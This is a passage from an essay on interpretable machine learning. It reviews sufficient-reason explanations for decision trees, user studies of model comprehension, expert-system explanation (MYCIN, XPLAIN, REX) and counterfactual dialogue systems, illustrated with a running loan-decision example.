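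The case against paths also assumes that a shorter reason is easier to understand. Izza and colleagues appeal to the limits of human cognition, but neither their study nor *No silver bullet* tests this assumption on readers. For the applicant, the shortest reason is "insufficient income". If she gets only that, she may raise her income and still be refused because of her debt and employment, so a longer explanation that gives both reasons serves her better.

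Counting features also ignores how a reason is worded. Izza and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a tree that predicts reoffending. A reason that gives a person's exact age and number of previous offences is less informative than one that gives the ranges over which the prediction stays the same, even though both use two features.

A highly redundant path can still make the reason for a decision clear. Izza and colleagues prove that if a model predicts 1 whenever at least one of *m* features is true, any tree for it has a path with *m* tests where a single feature is enough to determine the prediction. If a lender refused anyone with any of ten problems, an applicant with only the last problem tested would get a path that rules out nine problems and confirms one. By Izza and colleagues' measure, 90% of that path is redundant, but few people would have trouble saying why she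 was refused.

### Models that guarantee short reasons

Another response is to restrict the models so that every prediction has a short reason. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) count a family of models as interpretable only if, for some fixed number *k*, every decision has a sufficient reason with at most *k* features. Trees with a small fixed depth qualify, because a path of *k* tests uses at most *k* features. Linear models and decision lists don't qualify, because one decision may depend on a large share of the features.

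A tree's depth can overstate how many features are needed to explain its decisions. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least three of five conditions. Three features are always enough to explain a decision, but any tree for this rule has a path that tests all five. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a different family of models, called nested *k*-DNFs. Each model is a set of alternatives, each a combination of at most *k* conditions, and it predicts 1 if a case satisfies any of them. The alternatives draw their conditions from a *k*-by-*k* grid, always starting from the left of a row, which guarantees that predictions of 0 also have short explanations. In their experiments, these models were competitive with decision trees.

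They also prove that if every decision has a reason with at most *k* features, then 2*k*^*k* sets of features are enough to explain all the decisions, however many features the model has. That is 54 sets for *k* = 3, few enough to print in a leaflet, but 93,312 for *k* = 6. The result is therefore useful in practice to a human reader only when *k* is very small.

With rules of the right form, a person can read off a sufficient reason without any program. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) proves that if rules with different predictions never apply to the same case, and no rule contains a redundant condition, then the rule that fires is itself an irreducible reason. The lender could rewrite its tree in this form:

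- Refuse if income is insufficient.
- Refuse if debt is high and employment is short.
- Approve if income is sufficient and debt is low.
- Approve if income is sufficient and employment is long.

Every applicant can find a reason on this list with at most two conditions, although the original tree has paths with three tests. The first two lines both apply to the refused applicant, so she would learn about her income as well as her debt and employment.

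## Whether people understand interpretable models unaided

Only experiments can show whether applicants would find their reason on such a list, or follow a printed tree to the right leaf. Much of the experimental evidence dates from 2011 to 2022. Researchers measured several abilities, all called "understanding": predicting a model's output, saying what would change it, naming the most important feature, and noticing mistakes. Some also asked people whether they felt they understood. People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, even with the same model.

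### Predicting the output

People with some training find it easy to follow a small tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested 69 people on trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. The participants were data-mining experts, other IT specialists, and students who had taken at least an introductory course in data mining. They correctly classified an animal from a table of its attributes 97.6% of the time and took about 18 seconds on average.

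The depth of the leaf people had to reach affected their speed more than the number of leaves did. This supports Lipton's suggestion that one can judge a tree by the work a single prediction takes as well as by its size.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments on linear models. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people either saw its coefficients or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

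In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. They needed to know little more than that each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. A model with eight terms would count as sparse by most standards, so some models usually listed as interpretable may be too complex for an untrained reader to use.

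*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared interpretable models with black boxes in two studies of 168 people each. In one, people who worked in schools used models that predicted which students would fail. In the other, people who worked in real estate used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP charts.

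Bell and colleagues had 160 observations per group and found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes in how often people correctly predicted the output. In the schools study, people did best with the random forest that had no charts.

The comparison is weaker evidence against interpretable models than it sounds, because every participant saw a ranking of the features by overall importance, even with the "black box". A teacher who knows that first-year grades matter most can guess what the model will predict for a student with very poor ones. Participants also made only one prediction per system, and a guess between two possible outputs is right about half the time. The study still suggests that a tree diagram adds little for someone who already has the ranking and only has to choose between two outcomes.

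The way a model is laid out matters too. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared formats for showing a model's logic. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules. A decision table for the loan tree could look like this:

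| Income | Debt | Employment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | Any | Any | Refuse |
| Sufficient | Low | Any | Approve |
| Sufficient | High | Short | Refuse |
| Sufficient | High | Long | Approve |

Each applicant fits exactly one row of the table. The table gives the same decisions as the tree, so if applicants read the table more accurately than the tree, the lender can help them without adding anything to the model or explaining it further.

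### Saying what would change the output

An applicant deciding what to do next needs to know more than which leaf she reached. Piltaver and colleagues gave people a similar task. They showed them an animal and asked which of its attributes would have to change for the tree to put it in a different class, which would have to stay the same, and which were irrelevant. This is much like working out a contrastive explanation by hand.

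The share of correct answers fell to 87.7%, with experts getting 96% right and students 83%. The students had made mistakes on only about 3% of the classification questions, so some could follow a path correctly but not say how to get onto another one. They were also reading small trees about a familiar subject, and had answered a practice question correctly before starting. Applicants would not have taken a course in data mining, though the loan tree is smaller than most of the trees in the study.

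Readers of a formula can have a similar problem. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested both abilities by having participants calculate a model's output by hand and then work out the new output after a change in the input. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) gave people the coefficients of either a logistic regression or a linearised version of one and asked how the output would move, separating the direction of the change from its size.

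People were only slightly better at judging direction with the linearised model, but far better at judging size. Most said neither model was easier to use, and only one person chose the logistic regression. An applicant who knows that more income would help, but not how much more, still doesn't know whether to reapply.

### Naming the most important feature

Bell and colleagues also showed participants a case and the model's output, and asked which feature was most important to the system overall. Again they found no significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes as groups. But people who had the decision tree did worst in both studies. Many of them reportedly named the feature at the root, or one near the bottom of the diagram, although the instructions had told them how important each feature was.

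The loan tree shows how this goes wrong. Debt is at the root, so a reader with this habit would say that debt matters most. One way to check is to take each combination of the other two features and see whether changing the third would flip the decision:

| Feature changed | When the decision flips | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Always, unless debt is high and employment is short | 3 of 4 |
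| Debt | Only if employment is short and income is sufficient | 1 of 4 |
| Employment | Only if debt is high and income is sufficient | 1 of 4 |

By this measure, income matters most, even though it appears only below the root. In the redrawn tree, which makes identical decisions, income is at the root, so the same habit of judging a feature's importance by its position gives the right answer.

The habit is understandable, because the root is the only test that every applicant faces, and learning algorithms usually put a test there because it separates past cases well. "Most important" also has more than one meaning. The count above treats all combinations as equally common, but if nearly all applicants had sufficient incomes and short employment, debt would decide most cases. The diagram doesn't show how many applicants are of each kind, so a reader can't tell from it whether this is so.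 Leblanc had listed overall importance among the things that even a simple model leaves out.

The evidence for the root error is also uneven. In the schools study, 65 of the 83 people with a tree named the student's first-year grade, which was also the most popular answer for every other system. The error appeared mainly in the housing study, where 30 of the 76 people with a tree named the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground, and 20 the house grade. Of the 84 people with a linear regression, 71 named house grade. Bell and colleagues add that the question misled some participants because it came with a particular student or house, so they named the feature that mattered most for that case.

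### Noticing mistakes

A readable model doesn't always make errors easier to spot, though many people expect it to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with a one-bedroom apartment that had three bathrooms. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this overestimate than people who couldn't. The result was the same in their second experiment.

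In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers had distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth they warned some of the 800 participants about it. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the coefficients again did worse than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among people who got the warning.

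So transparency did harm under some procedures and not others. The warning that removed the harm was an addition to the model, but it gave people information about the apartment, not about how the model worked. It resembles the check for retired applicants that the loan tree would need.

Transparency did help the researchers themselves find the model's errors. They designed the strange apartments by checking how much value the model assigned to a bathroom and working out where that would make its predictions wrong. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. But they had expertise, time and a reason to look for faults, which their participants mostly lacked.

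Even experts don't always notice problems when they explore a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalized additive model and its charts, and five used SHAP charts for a black box. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted incomes jump at that age. Only four of the 11 raised any doubt about this. On average, the participants identified 2.5 of the six issues tested.

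One participant using the additive model saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence, wasn't sure why, and concluded that it "makes sense". The participant read the chart correctly but made the mistake of accepting the pattern without asking where it came from, so a component that put the chart into words would probably not have prevented it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed a larger group, 197 people with experience of machine learning, and the results were more favorable to interpretable models. People with the additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately than people with SHAP, and with less mental effort. For about half the participants, the researchers had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw scrambled charts from the additive model had less confidence in the underlying model than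 those who saw scrambled SHAP charts. The charts described different models, so the survey didn't purely test the two approaches, but the models were about equally accurate.

Even so, only 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant on the chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two chart types. These figures combine both tools, so the rate for the additive model alone could be higher or lower. About two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use.

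### Feeling that one understands

Participants in both of Bell and colleagues' studies found the interpretable systems more confusing than the black boxes. The paper's discussion reports no statistical difference on any of its four measures, but its results table shows significant differences in confusion in both studies and in perceived understanding in the housing study.

Much of the confusion in the schools study seems to have come from the linear regression, which was a formula with a cut-off. Of the 77 people who used it, 41 (53%) scored high on confusion, compared with 22 of 83 (27%) for the tree and 14 of 69 (20%) for the black box without charts. The rate for the regression was about twice that for the tree, so it would be misleading to summarize the study as showing that interpretable models confuse people.

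People's confidence is an unreliable guide to their performance. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the two-feature model with visible coefficients than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed its predictions no more closely. The second experiment didn't reproduce the difference in confidence. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who were more confident in their understanding tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). But the 11 data scientists the researchers had watched rated their understanding at 5.6 out of 7 on average, even though they missed more than half of the issues.

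People who say that users prefer explanations in words to trees also mostly cite ratings. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divided 286 people into eight groups that answered multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent. One group saw a tree with three true-or-false checks, and another saw no explanation. The other groups saw formats such as a sentence naming the most relevant feature, a counterfactual, similar past cases or the probability of each answer.

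People rated the sentences, counterfactuals and past cases as more explainable than the probabilities. The tree isn't on the paper's list of formats that beat probabilities, but that doesn't show that any of the other formats beat the tree. The researchers wrote the explanations and refined them in pilot studies, so a program generating sentences or counterfactuals from a real model might do worse. Because the explanations differed in content as well as format, the study, unlike tests that add text or dialogue to a single interpretable model, can't isolate the effect of putting a tree's own reasons into words.

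### Which results bear on "explainable"

Miller's definition concerns whether someone can understand the cause of a decision. The two most relevant tests are following a case to its prediction and saying what would change that prediction. The second is better because it requires some understanding of why the case received that prediction. People can follow a case through the branches without this understanding, since Sokol and Flach warned that people can carry out a procedure without understanding it.

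Asking someone to name the most important feature is a better test of whether they understand the whole model, which is the kind of understanding that interests Räz, than of whether they understand a single decision. A manager or regulator may need to understand the whole model, but a loan applicant could name the wrong feature and still know exactly why the lender refused her.

Catching a model's errors depends less directly on understanding the model, because it also requires knowledge of the world. Merry and colleagues acknowledged that a fully explained model can still be wrong. Someone who understands perfectly that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom, but knows nothing about apartments, won't object to the price it predicts for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

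Bell and colleagues interpret their results differently. They compare black boxes to televisions, which people can use without knowing how the picture gets onto the screen. In their view, a model may be explainable if people understand what it does, even if they don't know how it works. This seems right for someone who only has to anticipate a model's behaviour, but the refused applicant already knows the output. If she learned from a ranking that income is usually the most important feature, she still wouldn't know whether her own income contributed to the refusal. Equal scores at guessing outputs therefore don't show that a black box with a ranking is as explainable to her as the tree.

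These results also may not apply to loan applicants. Nobody in the experiments stood to lose a loan, and people with more at stake might read more carefully, or might panic. Bell and colleagues' participants spent only about nine or ten minutes on a survey that covered two systems, and a longer introduction might have corrected the root error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied only linear regression and say that trees and rule lists may give different results. Piltaver and colleagues used trees with no more than 11 leaves and suggest repeating the work in areas such as bank loans.

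More recent studies are not necessarily better designed. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a new type of additive model on 25 people, from novices to experts. All of them answered questions about the new model first and saw the rival model, an additive model with interactions between pairs of features, on only one dataset. As the paper acknowledges, this makes the comparison hard to interpret, since question order or dataset difficulty could explain part of any difference between the models.

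### A component, or something simpler

Poor results on these tests show that a readable model isn't always enough, but not that it needs a separate explanation component, because several of the failures have simpler remedies.

The apartment study is the clearest case for a smaller model. The two-feature and eight-feature models were almost equally accurate, but when people could see the coefficients, they were best at predicting the two-feature model's output and worst at predicting the eight-feature model's. A company choosing between two such models should drop the six extra features before paying for software to explain them. This remedy doesn't work when the extra features improve the predictions.

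Better display would probably help with the root error. The lender could put income at the top of the tree, or print the decision table instead. On a scale from −3 to 3, Piltaver and colleagues' respondents favoured a graphical tree over one in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names over meaningless ones by 1.54. The loan tree drawn earlier, with dashes and vertical bars, is in the style they liked least. The researchers didn't test whether people made fewer mistakes with the trees they preferred. They did find that people took longer and made more errors when checking statements that contained a negation, which is a reason to write "employment is long" rather than "employment is not short".

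Displaying a model well can't make its features understandable if they mean nothing to people, as with the embeddings described earlier. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) makes the same point about trees that split on such variables.

Training seems to work, or at least trained people do better. Experts were better than students at saying what would change a decision tree's output, and in Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately. But training is practical only for some recipients. A lender can send its loan officers on a course, but it can't reasonably expect every applicant it refuses to take one.

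The case for a separate component is strongest when people ask what would change the decision. Students with relevant training got about one answer in six wrong on small trees, and even the experts made some mistakes. A program that extracts contrastive explanations makes none if it works correctly, and it is fast. With three yes-or-no features, the lender could work out the answers for all eight kinds of applicant in advance and print them in a leaflet, so it wouldn't need to run a program for each applicant. With 20 such features there would be more than a million kinds, and a program would be the only practical way to answer each applicant's question.

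None of these experiments tested that remedy directly by giving one group a readable model and another group the same model with a program that extracts answers. The closest is the fourth apartment experiment, which added a warning to an otherwise identical display. Some indirect evidence comes from professionals who could read a model without help. For *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built an interactive interface for exploring models and gave it to data scientists. Participants asked to use it in their own work. They tailored their explanations to particular audiences and often had to trade simplicity against completeness. Explaining a model to someone else therefore takes additional work even for people who understand it, and an applicant given only a printed tree has to do that work alone.

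## Tracing a decision and justifying it

A program can extract answers to three of the refused applicant's four questions from the loan tree, but it can't tell her why the lender uses these rules and not others. When she asks "Why did you refuse me?", she may want a trace, which is a record of how the program got from her details to its output, or a justification, which explains what makes those steps right. Her path, "debt high, employment short", is a complete trace, but it gives no reason why short employment should count against an applicant.

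People who built expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s. An expert system applies rules supplied by specialists, and each rule is usually short enough to read. The present dispute began with arguments about whether such rules need further explanation.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN was a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended treatment. One of its rules applies to bacterial meningitis when the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial. If the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule counts this as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

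*A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes MYCIN's two main explanation commands. A doctor could type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion, or WHY to see the rule that made MYCIN ask a question. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) includes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The doctor types WHY three times. MYCIN replies first that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then that this will help determine whether the patient has received steroids, and finally that steroids bear on which organism is causing the infection.

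Each time the doctor asks WHY, MYCIN shows the next rule up the chain, but it never gives the medical reason for the last rule. The reason is that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN could apply the rule without that fact, and nobody had added it to the system.

Clancey noticed the gap when he used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. His best example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor needs to know this reason to judge when to break the rule, because a child with a deadly infection may die without the drug, which is worse than damage to her teeth.

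Clancey calls this causal knowledge "support". He found that the rules also left out their authors' strategy and classification of diseases and symptoms. For example, the rule about alcoholic patients requires the patient to be over 17. MYCIN's authors included this condition because they assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but a student could easily think that age affects the infection. Other features of MYCIN's behaviour had no justification. It considered alcoholism before steroids only because it tried its rules in the order they were entered.

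Clancey also couldn't always recover a reason by asking physicians. They often couldn't say why the rules they believed and followed were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively. He concluded that they had not been consciously going through the missing steps.

Clancey and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stated its strategy separately in general rules such as "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, used NEOMYCIN to explain why the program was pursuing a particular line of questioning. Clancey also describes a program that restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it stated that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat get into the lungs and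 leaves the patient more susceptible to infection. A reader still had to know how the organisms travel from the lungs to the brain's lining. The 40 restatements show that the scheme fits the rules, but not that students learn more from it.

### Keeping the designer's reasons

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) describes his work on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and ask questions aloud, and he answered their questions himself. Some wanted to know how the program calculated something, while others wanted a justification. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. A third group didn't understand the program's own questions and asked, for example,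 whether "stable" kidney function could include stable but abnormal function. The trials were informal and he did no formal analysis, but they show that people using such a program ask for more than a trace.

The old program could translate its code and its trace into English. If a doctor asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, its answer listed the top goal (beginning therapy), a step toward that goal (checking sensitivities), and the current step (checking sensitivity due to calcium). Swartout compares such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

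The designers had known what each step was for, but they had not put their reasons in the code. Swartout therefore had another program, XPLAIN, write the code and record how it did so. XPLAIN's domain model held medical facts, for example that high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Its domain principles held general methods, including one for anticipating toxicity by reducing a drug's dose when the patient has a finding that can add to the danger the drug poses. XPLAIN searched the facts for findings that fitted this principle, wrote an instruction for each, and stored the facts and the principle with that instruction.

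A doctor who asked the new program about calcium got these facts, followed by the conclusion that the program reduces the dose when calcium is high. Swartout tested XPLAIN by rebuilding major parts of the digitalis program and comparing the explanations before and after. The improvement is obvious in his examples. However, Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, thought the information best suited to the engineers who build such systems. Comparing sample texts also can't show whether doctors would use it.

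The rebuilding also exposed a medical error. The old program treated myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, as increasing a patient's sensitivity to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67. Its trace showed this step accurately. But myxedema didn't fit the principle that XPLAIN used for sensitivities, and when Swartout checked the medical literature, he found that the disease slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys. The program should instead have changed its estimate of how fast the drug leaves the body. Nobody could have found this error by comparing the trace with the code, because the two matched.

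XPLAIN did not justify every number it used. In one example, a patient's calcium level is 13, above a threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose by 0.8, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20. The causal facts justify a reduction, but not the choice of 20% over 30%. When XPLAIN needed a numerical weight, it prompted the developer for one.

### A separate line of explanation

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, did not change the expert system's reasoning but built a second problem-solver to explain the result. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the original reasoning substantially and add other information. According to Wick, human experts often can't remember the details of how they solved a problem, so they too reconstruct an account from what they remember and from other sources such as textbooks.

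The prototype, REX, filtered clues from the expert system's reasoning, then used its own store of knowledge to connect the remaining clues into an argument for the conclusion. Another module translated the argument into English. REX could therefore explain why a conclusion was reasonable, even if the expert system had reached it through reasoning no user could follow. Lacave and Díez describe how REX worked but report no trial with users.

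The loan tree refused the applicant without using her income. A separate explainer could justify the refusal on the grounds that her income was insufficient and she would have struggled to make the repayments. That may be a better justification than anything on her path through the tree, but it is a false account of what the program did. Wick accepts this kind of substitution, and suggests explaining the solution with a more understandable strategy when the system's own is too complicated for a user.

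A sound argument for one decision can hide a bad method that will give the wrong answer in the next case, and today's text generators carry the same risk. Wick also points out that using an explainer to justify a rule learned from experience might reveal exceptions that the learning system missed. This only helps if someone examines the cases where the justification fails, instead of having the explainer find a more persuasive one.

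These ideas had little effect on ordinary software. In 2004 Lacave and Díez wrote that most expert systems of the day explained even less than MYCIN had.

### Thresholds that come from data

The reasons behind MYCIN's rules often existed somewhere, in a textbook or an author's head. A learned tree may have thresholds that nobody ever had a reason for. Suppose the lender's records contain eight past borrowers with high debt:

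| Months in job | 3 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 28 | 35 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Default | Default | Default | Default | Repaid | Repaid | Default | Repaid |

The learning algorithm chooses the cut-off that best separates the defaulters from the rest. Any cut-off between 20 and 28 months misclassifies one borrower, and every other cut-off misclassifies at least two. The algorithm takes the midpoint, so "short employment" means less than 24 months. The model therefore refuses an applicant with high debt and 22 months in her job. If the records had included one more borrower, who had been in his job for 22 months and repaid, the cut-off would have moved to 21 and she would have gone on to the income test.

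If she asks why the limit is 24 months, the lender can describe how the algorithm chose it. That description would be a trace of the training, and even that trace isn't in the tree. The records partly justify having a limit, because all four borrowers below it defaulted and three of the four above it repaid, but they don't justify choosing 24 months over 21.

### A large weight on an uninformative feature

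The gap can be wider in linear models, where a feature may have a large weight without being associated with the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) credits Haufe and colleagues (2014) with showing why this makes weights misleading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model has to adjust for age to use a reading well.

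With invented numbers, suppose the normal reading is 120 for young people and 140 for old people, and the disease adds 10:

| Patient | Reading | Normal for age | Reading minus normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Young, ill | 130 | 120 | 10 |
| Old, healthy | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Old, ill | 150 | 140 | 10 |

If the four types are equally common, half the young people and half the old people are ill, so the normal reading for someone's age reveals nothing about whether they have the disease. The actual reading isn't enough either, because 130 means illness in a young person and 140 means health in an old one. But the model

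score = 1 × reading − 1 × normal for age

separates the ill from the healthy perfectly. It has two terms and anyone can check its arithmetic, yet the uninformative feature has as large a weight as the reading. Someone who took the weights as facts about the disease would conclude that age protects against it.

Unlike asthma in the pneumonia data described earlier, which was associated with survival, this feature has no association with the outcome. Its weight is still correct, and removing the feature would make the predictions worse.

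A standard explanation method wouldn't help. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common methods have the same problem with suppressors as raw weights. For a healthy old patient, interventional SHAP gives the reading a value of +5, because it is 5 above the average of 135. It gives the normal reading for her age a value of −10, because that is 10 above the average of 130. The uninformative feature therefore appears twice as influential as the informative one. These values are faithful to the model, as Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem guarantees.

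*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* argues that a feature should be called important only if it has a genuine statistical relationship with the outcome. That rule is sensible for a researcher who wants to learn about the disease, but bad for a patient who asks how the model arrived at her score, since her age did change it. Both also need to know that blood pressure rises with age, because the negative weight then makes sense as a correction. That fact comes from medicine and can't be derived from the two weights.

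### Interpretable but not explainable

In physics, some researchers use the word "explainable" for this link to outside knowledge. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines interpretability by a model's structure and explainability by its scientific content. A model is interpretable if people can understand or approximate how it turns inputs into outputs, and explainable if they can also connect what it has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant because its form would be the same, but it would no longer describe the world.

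By these definitions, a model can be interpretable but not explainable, which Gambhir and colleagues consider relatively common. Their example is a convolutional layer, the part of an image-processing network that scans for small patterns. Researchers can display the patterns it has learned and see where in an image it responds, but often can't relate them to anything physically meaningful. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a model generally isn't explainable without being interpretable, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before connecting it to a theory.

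Gambhir and colleagues also write that shallow decision trees and simple linear models may be both interpretable and explainable, because their parameters have a meaning. But a familiar name alone doesn't make a parameter explainable. Everyone knows what "months in job" means, but nothing known about lending justifies a cutoff of exactly 24 months. The blood-pressure model is a better example because a doctor can explain both of its weights. To someone who doesn't know that blood pressure rises with age, though, the same formula is interpretable but not explainable. The distinction therefore depends on what people know about the subject as well as on the model.

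### Whether a missing justification is a defect

One could object that this asks too much of an explanation, because a justification is about patients or borrowers, while an explanation of a model is about the model. Merry and colleagues take this view, and so does Rudin.

The objection is right about the trace of the old digitalis program. The trace correctly showed that the program multiplied the dose by 0.67 for myxedema, and a paragraph about kidneys would not have made it more accurate. The fault was in the program. If an explanation had to show that its model was right, nobody could explain a bad model, and bad models are often the ones people most need to understand.

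But the objection narrows what "explanation" covers, which also narrows the claim that an interpretable model is its own explanation. The claim then means only that the loan tree is a complete explanation of what it computes. The applicant who asks why short employment should count against her wants the rule justified, and the lender can't do that by pointing out that its explanation of the tree is complete.

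Defenders of interpretable models can better reply that readers can supply the justification themselves, or notice that there is none, as with the asthma rule. This is an advantage over a black box, but it depends on the reader. In the apartment experiments, seeing the coefficients didn't help people correct the model's mistakes. A loan applicant usually knows much less about lending than a doctor does about asthma.

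In the 1970s, Clancey thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. Ten years after his original paper, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) calls it a design rationale, which doesn't prove the rule right but helps people work out later why someone wrote it, and improve it. The lender can therefore explain honestly why it adopted a rule, even if it turns out to be mistaken about how borrowers behave.

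A program that only extracts facts from the tree can't give that answer, because the lender's reasons aren't in the tree. The lender has to record them separately, and could do so without explanation software by printing a paragraph about each test beside the diagram. Swartout warned that stored text and code can change independently, so if the lender retrains its tree and the limit moves from 24 months to 21, the printed paragraph may still justify the old limit. A program could print up-to-date counts of the past borrowers on each side of the limit who repaid, but somebody who understands lending would still have to decide whether those figures are a good enough reason to refuse people.

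## What explanation components add, and how they can mislead

Wick and Thompson gave an expert system a second program solely to explain its conclusions. Miller suggests something similar for modern AI systems. He argues that a system needs a separate model of its own decision-making, used only for explanation, and that even a model people can already read, such as a decision tree, could have one. This extra model might record which properties the system detected, or mark the features worth mentioning to a user. Miller also allows it to approximate the original model if that makes it more suitable for explaining.

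Approximating a decision tree is a bad idea, because the approximation can get wrong something that anyone could read off the tree itself. For example, *Programs as Black-Box Explanations* (2016) describes a method that treats a trained model as a black box and searches for a short program that accounts for a prediction. For a tree that predicts hospital readmissions, the method found a program that the paper calls "almost correct", except that it assumes the patient is alive. The deletion algorithm described earlier also shortens explanations, but it can't make this kind of mistake because it works from the tree itself. Most explanation components built for trees also work this way.

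### Answering questions from the leaves

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe Glass-Box, a voice assistant that answers questions about a decision tree trained on German credit data. The user picks one of ten fictional applicants and can ask four kinds of question:

- "Why?" gets the shortest counterfactual, meaning the fewest changes that would have reversed the decision.
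- "Why despite?" gets a counterfactual that avoids a feature the user names.
- "Why given?" gets one that includes a feature the user names.
- "What if?" lets the user change some facts and hear the new decision.

A user can keep asking and get longer counterfactuals until none are left. If the refused applicant in the loan example asked "Why?", a correct answer would be that she needed a sufficient income and low debt. If she couldn't reduce her debt, she could ask "Why despite debt?" and learn that a sufficient income and longer employment would also have been enough. Rudin objected that a lender doesn't know which change is easier for an applicant, but the lender doesn't need to know this if the applicant can ask again.

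To find a counterfactual, Glass-Box represents each path through the tree as a set of answers to the tree's tests. It then searches for a leaf with the opposite decision whose path has answers that differ as little as possible from those on the applicant's path. Only tests that appear on both paths count toward the difference.

Taken literally, this rule produces false advice for the refused applicant. Her path is "debt high, employment short". One approval path is "debt low, income sufficient", which shares only the debt test with hers, so the distance is 1. The other approval path differs from hers only on employment, so its distance is also 1. The income test adds nothing in either case because it isn't on her path. A program that relied on this distance alone would report that low debt, or longer employment, would have got her the loan. Both claims are false because her income is insufficient.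 The distance Sokol and Flach describe doesn't handle such cases, though their working program may, since they set out to find the fewest changes to the applicant's own data.

The program in Maruf and colleagues' 2023 paper avoids the problem by comparing each alternative path with the person's actual values, including those the tree never tested. For the refused applicant, this gives the two correct answers. Whether explanations drawn from the tree are truthful about it depends on which comparison the programmer chose, although Sokol and Flach state that they always are.

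Six AI experts and 11 visitors to a research festival gave informal feedback on Glass-Box. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised ones contained what they wanted to know. The most common worry was that nobody could argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. Sokol and Flach also noticed that people tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, where it might not hold. The researchers had approached only people who showed interest in the device, and they didn't test anyone's understanding, so the feedback is weak evidence that dialogue helps.

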